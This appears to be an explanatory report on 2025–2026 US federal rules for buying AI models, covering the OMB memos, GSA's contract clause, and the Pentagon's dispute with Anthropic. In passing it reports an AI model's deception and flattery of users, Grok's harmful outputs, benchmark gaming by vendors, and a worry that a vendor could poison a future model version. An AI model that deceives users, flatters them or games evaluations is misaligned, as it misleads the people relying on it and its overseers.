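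Some of these questions concern safety work. For example, an agency can ask what kinds of output the model's safety filters block. But OMB wants the answer as evidence of neutrality, and the only red-teaming on the list is for bias. An agency could use the answer to criticise a filter as easily as to reward one, depending on what its officials consider ideological.

A footnote in M-26-04 lets agencies use vendors' documents more broadly when they compare bids, provided the request for bids lists the relevant criteria. An agency concerned about dangerous capabilities could therefore award points for the safety tests described in a system card, although OMB does not suggest doing so.

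The contract should also make these requirements "material" to the vendor's eligibility and payment. The agency then has grounds to end the contract for default if it finds a breach that the vendor refuses to correct. A vendor that fixes each bad answer after a complaint is therefore fairly safe from termination for default, even if the model keeps producing new ones.

These rules apply to every request for a language model issued after December 11, 2025, including requests for other software that contains one. Agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them. They had until March 11, 2026 to update their buying procedures and give staff a way to report model answers that violate the principles. Models that an agency obtains under a free, open-source licence are exempt. National security systems are also exempt, although OMB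 encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

The Pentagon sent its buyers detailed instructions more than seven months after the March deadline. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20, 2026 memorandum from John Tenaglia, who directs the Pentagon's contracting policy. Tenaglia wrote that compliance with the White House's directives was mandatory and supplied three templates: one for deciding which documents a purchase requires, one for requesting them from bidders, and one for writing the principles into a contract. Officials may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, so two military buyers could demand quite different evidence from the same developer.

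### Who checks the vendor's answers

Merve Hickok works at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group that has pressed OMB for stricter buying rules for years. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), she supports the aim of unbiased AI but objects that vendors largely assess themselves. A developer chooses the tests, runs them and reports the scores, and it can tune a model to do well on a popular test without improving how the model behaves in real use. More than 20 procurement officials she interviewed said that AI needs thorough, independent evaluation.

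Hickok acknowledges that M-25-22 requires agencies to evaluate the AI they buy. That rule still applies, so vendors do not assess everything themselves. But M-25-22 concerns how well a product does its job, so an agency can satisfy it by testing how accurately a chatbot summarises reports. M-26-04 does not direct agencies to run their own tests for political bias. The government also said that the models on USAi, its shared AI platform, had no guardrails beyond those the developers provided.

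Hickok's complaint about system cards is harder to answer. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 4 model without one. According to Hickok, xAI acknowledged deception, flattery of users and political bias in a card it published later, but gave no meaningful detail about what it had done to reduce them. The card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". Since OMB sets no minimum content, a vendor could presumably meet the basic requirement with either card.

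She also criticises the feedback route because complaints go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. OMB partly addresses this by requiring agencies to set up their own reporting process for staff. The memo gives no equivalent right to complain to the government to members of the public who get a false answer from an agency's chatbot.

### Grok as a test of enforcement

On August 28, 2025, more than 30 advocacy groups wrote to Vought asking him to keep Grok out of federal agencies. They argued that the model was ideologically biased, lacked safety testing and was incompatible with Trump's order (Axios, 2025). Most of the groups opposed many of Trump's other policies, but here they asked his administration to follow its own rule. According to Hickok, whose organisation belonged to the coalition, their evidence included answers from Grok that promoted the conspiracy theory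 of a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

Four weeks later GSA made Grok available to every federal agency for 18 months at 42 cents per agency. The agreement came five days before M-25-22's terms began to apply and eleven weeks before OMB issued M-26-04.

In October the groups, led by the consumer advocacy organisation Public Citizen, repeated their request in *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025). They wrote again in Public Citizen's *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok* after Grok generated sexualised images of women and apparent minors without consent. M-24-18 would have required vendors of general-purpose AI to use best practices against such images. The later memos do not, and their requirements that AI be truthful and nonpartisan would not necessarily cover them.

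Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an inaccurate model were "pretty harsh". According to Common Dreams, Public Citizen has claimed that he also said several times that Grok violated the order. The remark Hickok quotes is a general warning that does not mention Grok. She found in March 2026 that the administration had imposed no repercussions and was still expanding Grok's use. By then Grok was on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that serves more than 3 million military and civilian staff.

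In July 2026 Public Citizen asked OMB for its records on Grok under the freedom of information law. It wrote in *FOIA Request Seeks OMB Records on Grok AI's Use* (2026) that, to its knowledge, OMB had not published any final finding on whether Grok complied. OMB may have reviewed the model without publishing the result.

There are no public reports of an agency refusing or dropping a vendor under the three memos. Some agencies may have done so quietly, since they can reject a bid without announcing their reasons. But the government does not appear to have used the memos against Grok, even though the case was prominent and the complaints were detailed.

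The terms of the deal help explain why. Because the agreement predated M-26-04, agencies had to add the new requirements only where practicable. Threatening to withhold payment also gave the government little leverage, because the payment was only 42 cents. xAI stood to gain mainly from access to federal staff and the prospect of charging much more later, so the government would have had to threaten that future business. But federal officials wanted cheap access to several competing models, and dropping one would have worked against that aim.

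The government has been tougher with Anthropic, but using a different power. In September 2026 the company was still designated a supply chain risk after refusing the Pentagon's terms for use, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", now the administration's official term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Their promises concern developer safety practices much more directly than anything in M-25-22 or M-26-04.

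*Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Executive Order, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An internal team will confirm that the controls work and that the company corrects problems. An independent outside auditor will assess the safeguards, and a committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

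The accord had no deadlines at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that on December 3 the White House published dates the companies had agreed with its AI task force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold its first board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its deadlines before anyone outside had examined a model.

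The commitments are voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The government could make these promises binding through its purchases, but there is no sign that it has. All three OMB memos predate the accord. The executive order that Trump signed the same day mainly sets the words agencies use for AI. Tenaglia's guidance to military buyers, issued three weeks later, deals with truth-seeking and neutrality. No published description of the accord mentions a link to federal contracts, although an agency may have made one without publicising it.

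Companies may still suspect that their sales depend on cooperation. Emil Michael, a vice-chair of the task force that settled the dates, is also the Pentagon official who said in September that Anthropic's designation remained in force. Such an unwritten threat can influence a developer, but it doesn't entitle an agency to see an audit or to end a contract over bad results.

Adding a written condition would not require a new law. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA began using its contract clause for language models before formal rulemaking. An agency buying a chatbot in 2027 could also ask bidders for their outside auditor's findings and score them on the answers, since M-25-22 already directs agencies to look for new AI risks before choosing a supplier.

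## The contract clause for language models sold to US agencies

OMB's memos apply to vendors only through contract terms, and GSA has written such terms for language models in clause GSAR 552.239-7001. The first draft, from March 2026, prohibited models from refusing government requests on the basis of the vendor's policies. The version that took effect on October 19 mainly protects government data but also requires vendors to tell the buyer when an update weakens a model's safeguards.

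### How GSA changes many contracts together

GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts with commercial suppliers. Each supplier agrees on prices and terms with GSA in advance, so agencies can place orders without negotiating a new contract each time. GSA revises the standard terms through a "refresh" and asks existing suppliers to accept the changes in a mass modification. JD Supra's *Total GSA Schedule Makeover* explains that this keeps terms consistent across contracts at different stages. A supplier that rejects a mass modification puts its sales to many agencies at risk, so GSA can exert more pressure than any one agency could.

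Suppliers have some room to negotiate. The law firm Bradley (2026) advised them to negotiate during the 60-day window for accepting the March draft, because a company that signed before negotiating would probably lose its chance to change the terms.

GSA issued the final clause as a "class deviation", which replaces part of the agency's purchasing regulation for a whole group of contracts without first going through formal rulemaking. That regulation, the GSAR, supplements the government-wide rules. Will reports that contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts, could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts at their discretion. GSA planned to add it to schedule contracts through a refresh on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

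The clause stays in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through rulemaking, which would include another round of public comment. GSA could therefore drop it about as easily as OMB dropped the software attestations.

### Seven months of drafts

GSA released the first draft on March 6 through the schedule's own comment process, which gave companies very little time to respond (Sheppard Mullin, *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*, 2026). The draft followed the government's public break with Anthropic over limits on military use (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). GSA then postponed the clause and extended the comment period to April 3. It published a second draft on June 17, held a listening session in July and accepted comments until August 3. It received more than 75 comments that summer.

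| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Banned if based on the vendor's discretionary policies | Licence behind the ban cut back | Ban probably gone |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | Stricter duty | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Screening for foreign control | Foreign-control rules, with an exception for some open models |
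| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every company behind the AI | Tied to four roles in the supply chain | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing a failed system | Vendor pays, with no cap | Contracting officer sets a cap | Capped at 25% of the order |

GSA does not expect to explain its changes line by line, so outsiders mostly have to guess which comments persuaded it. One clear influence is a test that Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, proposed at the July session for deciding which records of the government's AI use deserve protection. The final clause contains nearly the same test.

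### The ban on refusals

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The licence barred the system from refusing to produce an answer or analysis because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA did not define that phrase, but presumably meant policies that no law required.

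A model may refuse a request because of its training, because of standing instructions from the developer, or because a separate filter blocks the answer. The draft would apparently have made vendors remove the instructions and filters, at least for government users, but it did not require anyone to change a model's weights, so refusals learned in training could stay. A developer that relied on filters to block help with weapons would therefore have lost more protection than one that had trained its model to refuse. The ban might have encouraged developers to train refusals into their models, because the government could not demand their removal.

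The draft also overrode any conflicting policy of the contractor or of the company supplying the model. However, when placing an order, an agency and a contractor could agree to revise the paragraph containing the ban, though not the paragraphs on American AI and neutrality. A vendor whose model an agency badly wanted might therefore have negotiated exemptions from the ban for individual orders.

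By June GSA had replaced the licence for any lawful purpose with a narrower one, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the change in its comments (PSC, 2026).

The ban was probably removed from the final clause, though the evidence for this is indirect. The ban depended on the licence that GSA cut back, and Will, who quotes the final clause at length, reports no such duty. Civil liberties advocates who reviewed the final text had reason to object to such a ban, but they complained about other wording.

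The final clause still takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service. But if it no longer gives agencies a right to an answer, a vendor's rule against helping with weapons does not conflict with it, and the model can keep refusing such requests. An agency that wants more can try to negotiate its own "any lawful use" term, as the Pentagon has done.

### What industry won and lost

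Pullin and colleagues note that the duty to follow the Unbiased AI Principles became stricter between March and June. BSA, which represents software companies, called the duty infeasible. GSA removed the list of principles and most mentions of the term from the final text. A vendor must instead use reasonable efforts to make its model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must still acknowledge uncertainty.

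*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its title from Tillipman's response to the changes, which she said showed how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. GSA could not drop the subject altogether, because Trump's order and M-26-04 still apply to agencies. Vendors must therefore provide, on request, documents and testing methods related to the principles, and the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but said she did not know what that phrase meant. She feared that officials could label particular content ideological and refuse to work with a vendor because of it.

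The March ban on foreign AI covered any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) pointed out that a statute already exempts commercial information technology from the Buy American Act, and that M-25-22 only states a preference for American AI. The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, also argued in *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the ban would not work. In June, GSA replaced the ban with risk-based screening.

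Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir still worried that the June draft might exclude open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Anyone can download an open model, so its developer may have no contract with the company that uses it and no reason to sign one. GSA responded by exempting contractors from having to pass the foreign-control rules down for open-source components, or for "fully open" models whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. The exception does not cover models whose developers publish only the weights, so a contractor that runs one on its own servers is apparently still responsible for the model's origin.

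Companies disagreed about who should comply. BSA wanted GSA to limit the clause to developers of language models, because firms that only provide a service built on one could not meet its terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) similarly argued that most contractors neither own nor run the model they sell. Nvidia, which designs chips and publishes open models, argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

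GSA took Nvidia's approach, which makes sense for a clause about data because a firm that never receives an agency's files cannot leak them. But the approach works badly for safety, because the company that trains a model decides how to test it for dangerous capabilities, even if it never sees a government prompt.

GSA did not accept every industry request. Palantir had wanted the whole rule withdrawn. BSA had asked for a wider exception for commercial products, but the final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools in which a language model is an important feature. The final clause also strengthened the government's right to suspend a model. A GSA spokesperson said the agency had used the comments to remove duplicate burdens, clarify obligations and make the clause more workable commercially. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, saw many improvements but said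 that parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

### What a vendor now owes the government

Most of the clause covers what a vendor may do with government data, meaning what officials enter into a model and what it produces for them. The March draft barred vendors from using this data to train or improve models for anyone else, using it to guide their advertising or sales, or keeping it longer than the contract allowed. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes similar bans in the June version. Under the final text, firms that provide hosting, support, security or maintenance may see the data only as far as their work requires.

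The clause also covers "government usage context", GSA's term for information that exists because the government used the model and that either reveals how the government works or supports a material inference about its non-public activities. For example, a log showing that a bank regulator's staff suddenly began asking about one bank every day could reveal an investigation, even if the log contained none of their questions. The definition includes records that reveal something only in combination, so a vendor cannot avoid the clause by showing that each entry is harmless by itself.

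A contractor that materially violates the clause must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours. In the March draft, the 72-hour deadline applied to security incidents, and the vendor also had to notify the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and send daily updates.

Three further terms concern how the model behaves.

The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases biased output, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the model less capable or truthful. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) had objected to the June draft's absolute wording on material changes and asked for time to correct problems. The final notice requirement still does little to constrain developers, who can release any change as long as they report it.

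The government may also run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. The March draft required the contractor to supply tools for these tests, which would have covered the system "as deployed and configured for government users". This limits their value for safety, because they would miss dangerous answers that the underlying model can produce but a filter may block in the government's version. A thief who stole the weights could run the model without that filter.

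Finally, the government can suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem and, according to the law firm PilieroMazza, required the government to give the vendor enough information to fix it. The change lets agencies act quickly without proving a breach. It also lets an official suspend a model for political reasons, although that decision might still face a legal challenge.

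If the government ends a contract for cause, the vendor can owe the cost of removing the system and returning to normal work, up to 25% of the affected order. The March draft had no cap, but vendors would have owed these costs only for violating the Unbiased AI Principles.

### When an update makes a model refuse less

Suppose a developer releases a new version of its model on March 1. The new version answers some questions about growing dangerous bacteria that the old one refused. The Agriculture Department uses the model to summarise reports on animal disease, under a contract that contains the final clause.

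If the department bought the model directly from the developer, the developer must tell the contracting officer by March 8, assuming the seven days begin with the release. Under the March 2026 draft, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change, which would give more time to a developer that noticed the effect late. The developer also makes the initial decision about whether the change is material. If it believes the update merely stopped the model from wrongly refusing harmless questions from microbiologists, it may not notify the department.

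Suppose an integrator sold the system to the department and the developer runs the model on its own servers. The developer handles the department's prompts, so the integrator must pass the clause down to the developer. The developer reports to the integrator, which reports to the department. If the integrator's seven days also begin with the release, a developer that takes five days to report leaves the integrator two.

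If a cloud company runs the model instead and the developer never receives government data, the developer probably owes no notice. The cloud company and the integrator then have to find the change themselves, by reading the developer's release notes or testing the new version. If the contractor misses the deadline and this is a material violation, it must also report the violation within 72 hours.

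Once the department knows about a change, it can test the new version. To measure the difference, it needs the old version's results on the same questions, which it may be unable to get if the developer has already switched that version off. GSA's March draft asked contractors to make a reasonable effort to provide both versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major update and 15 for a minor one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post on the final clause, says the clause still combines notice of changes with access to the new model and tests by the buyer. Zava recommends that private buyers copy this arrangement, but warns them not to assume that they have GSA's bargaining power.

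The department can then keep using the model or suspend it. Ending the contract for cause would be harder, because a contractor that reported the change on time may not have broken any term. If the contractor had broken a term on a $2 million order, it could owe up to $500,000 towards the cost of removing the system.

The department cannot make the developer restore the refusals for its other customers. According to published accounts of the clause, the developer also has no duty to warn those customers or a public safety body, so a private laboratory that uses the same model may never learn what the department found. The department might not object to the update, since its own scientists may have complained about the old refusals. GSA has given agencies information and a way out of the contract, and has left each agency to decide how much safety it wants.

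### What a buyer can demand for 47 cents

GSA also negotiates discounts for all agencies under a programme called OneGov. xAI offered Grok for 42 cents per agency, Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency until November 15, 2026, and Anthropic offered a government version of Claude for $1 per user until the end of October (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

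If the final clause applied to a 47-cent order, the cap on removal costs would be about 12 cents. As with Grok, the developer's main financial interest is in later sales at a higher price.

A buyer in this position can still ask for things that are easy for the developer to do, such as keeping the buyer's files out of training data or sending a notice after an update. It can hardly expect the developer to delay a release by months for a few cents. Suspension remains a better threat than withholding payment, because it denies the vendor the users it hoped to win.

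That threat weakens as agencies build their work around the product. Wilkinson describes agencies dealing with their dependence on promotional prices as the first deals expired. In a statement on renewals, GSA promised to "work to ensure continued access to critical tools", which gives vendors little reason to fear losing the account. The low prices may also leave agencies with fewer alternatives by discouraging competitors that cannot afford to give their products away. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reports that GSA did not sign such a contract until October 2026.

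The newest agreements restore some of the buyer's leverage. On October 27 GSA announced a 40% discount on Anthropic's charges for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, with no minimum purchase. OpenAI had moved to charging by use the month before. An agency whose usage would cost $4 million at full price would now pay Anthropic $2.4 million, enough that losing the agency would matter to the company. Without a minimum purchase, the agency can also cut its spending before the contract ends by moving part of its work to another model. But the research firm Gartner warns that buyers struggle to predict their costs under usage-based pricing, and an agency with an unexpectedly large bill may have little money left to test models or prepare a second supplier.

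Anthropic's agreement came eight days after the clause became mandatory for new contracts. Wilkinson reports the discount but no additional safety condition. GSA could have offered to accept a smaller discount in return for the results of Anthropic's tests for dangerous capabilities, for example. There is no public sign that it has proposed this kind of trade to any vendor.

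## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

The Pentagon had already barred Claude from its systems when GSA announced its discount on the model in October 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop those limits and threatened it with penalties much more serious than losing a contract.

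### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, recounts the history, most of which is undisputed. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users also used Claude through Palantir, a defence contractor whose Maven software runs on classified networks.

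Anthropic's policy for these customers was looser than its commercial one. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the ruling in the other lawsuit, describes one example of autonomous warfare, a system that identifies a target, decides that it meets the criteria for attack, and launches the strike by itself. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

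In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over the use of Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might collect more than its user intended. He also thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

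In a memo on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier. He gave the department 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services. He also told officials to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman thinks this instruction covers technical safeguards as well as contract terms. GSA's March draft clause on refusals would have applied a similar rule to civilian agencies.

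The military operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on January 3 added to the distrust. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology in the operation. Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael identified no attempt by the company to prevent it.

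Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

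The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He said that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began to end their use of Claude within days.

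Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3, relying on a memo in which Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. In a March 4 email to Amodei about the latest contract wording, Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here," but no deal followed.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to Tillipman, the two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and Sam Altman later admitted that it was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". By March 2, after a public backlash, he had announced an amendment that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use its services. The company released only extracts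 of the contract, so outsiders cannot compare the full terms.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | Any lawful use |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Limits set by existing law and Pentagon policy |
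| First to interpret the limits | Anthropic | The government |
| Technical control after delivery | None on military systems | Cloud access, monitoring and filters |

Anthropic wanted bans written in its own words and the power to enforce them, while OpenAI's limits mostly refer to laws and policies that government lawyers interpret. OpenAI says the contract ties its limits to those laws and policies "as they exist today", but the extracts do not show what would happen if the Pentagon rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons.

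Suppose a military office buys phone location records and asks a model to trace everyone who attended a protest. Anthropic could object that this is mass surveillance, even if no court had forbidden it. Under OpenAI's terms, the Pentagon could reply that its lawyers consider the work lawful, and the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" might then permit it. Tillipman acknowledges that the phrase could simply reinforce the ban, but she thinks the rest of the agreement suggests that it weakens the ban.

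The word "intentionally" leaves another gap. An analyst might ask the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and receive an answer that also reveals where hundreds of Americans live and whom they meet. The Pentagon could call this incidental because the analyst did not intend to watch Americans. Tillipman warns that the qualifier may make the ban ineffective unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products like this. Anthropic's wording was also ambiguous, since someone would have had to decide how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass".

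A technical safeguard can prevent a breach that a contract would only let the supplier complain about afterward. OpenAI says that it provides its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, controls access to them, and can update the classifiers that detect prohibited requests. It also keeps staff with security clearances involved. Anthropic had no such control over the version of Claude it built for national security customers. That version recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not see them, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

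OpenAI therefore accepted weaker wording but apparently kept more practical power to block a request than Anthropic had. Tillipman suggests that the Pentagon preferred OpenAI's arrangement because it removed the risk of a supplier disabling a model during an operation. But a company that hosts its model and updates the filters seems better able to disable it than one that has handed its model over.

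OpenAI may be unable to use this power in practice. The published terms do not settle what happens if its filters block a lawful order, and Hegseth's memo suggests the order should prevail. Altman told his staff that they do not get to make operational decisions. He hoped the government would tolerate safeguards that annoy it if the models were good enough.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. The older law, from 2010, covers the Defense Department's national security systems and defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" such a system. The 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act is broader, covering "any person" who may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Both laws require the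 government to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the challenge under the 2010 law, along with challenges to Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. She temporarily blocked all three measures on March 26 and ruled against the government on August 27. In her view, the law concerns covert acts such as planting malicious code, and a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for stopping military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

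Lin also found the Pentagon's technical case weak. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle, but the government offered no evidence and later dropped the claim. It argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. She also noted that Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating the contract, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The Pentagon's rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence.

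Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, which supports her finding on motive. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

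Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

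Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, so it did not matter that Anthropic may have noble intentions. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority also found it insufficient that Anthropic could not reach installed models, because the Pentagon would need new versions and Anthropic would shape those too.

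The majority did not require Hegseth to study each contractor's uses of Claude before excluding Anthropic. It also excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, considered the company's response and confirmed the decision in June, so the judges thought earlier notice would have made no difference.

On free speech, the majority relied on the order of events, in a part of the opinion that Reason reproduces in *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of military AI. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term.

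Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she concluded that it must also mean something deceptive and intentionally subversive. On her reading, the law would not cover an honest supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions. She had said at the hearing in May that she saw no evidence of malice, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Because she decided that the law did not authorise the designation, she did not reach the free speech question. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a narrower purpose.

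The two courts can both be right about the statutes, because one statute covers "any person" and the other only "an adversary". The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. The courts disagree about why Hegseth acted. The D.C. Circuit majority's timeline explains why he acted in late February, but not why he went beyond declining to renew a contract. Lin's account better explains the severity of his action, though she was also judging Trump's order and the ban on unrelated business, which were not before the D.C. Circuit.

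On October 13 Anthropic asked the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. There was no public sign of a decision by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

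### Customers lost and supporters gained

Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that more than 100 enterprise customers had contacted it to express fear, confusion and doubt about being associated with the company. Lin's ruling gives no total for those that paused or stopped using Claude, but it describes one partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, that switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Many defence contractors were also looking to stop relying on Claude before Lin intervened. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

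If all the government's measures took effect, Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients tied to the Pentagon. It estimated its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". The government offered no evidence to rebut this forecast, but Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, because it had to show serious harm to win an injunction. By September the company was saying the designation had already cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

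The government pointed to news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave the reports little weight because her order had already suspended the measures she was reviewing. But that order did not cover the designation under the 2018 law, which stayed in force throughout. The growth suggests that Anthropic could survive being excluded only from Pentagon work. A ban on doing business with any company that also supplied the military would have been much more dangerous to it.

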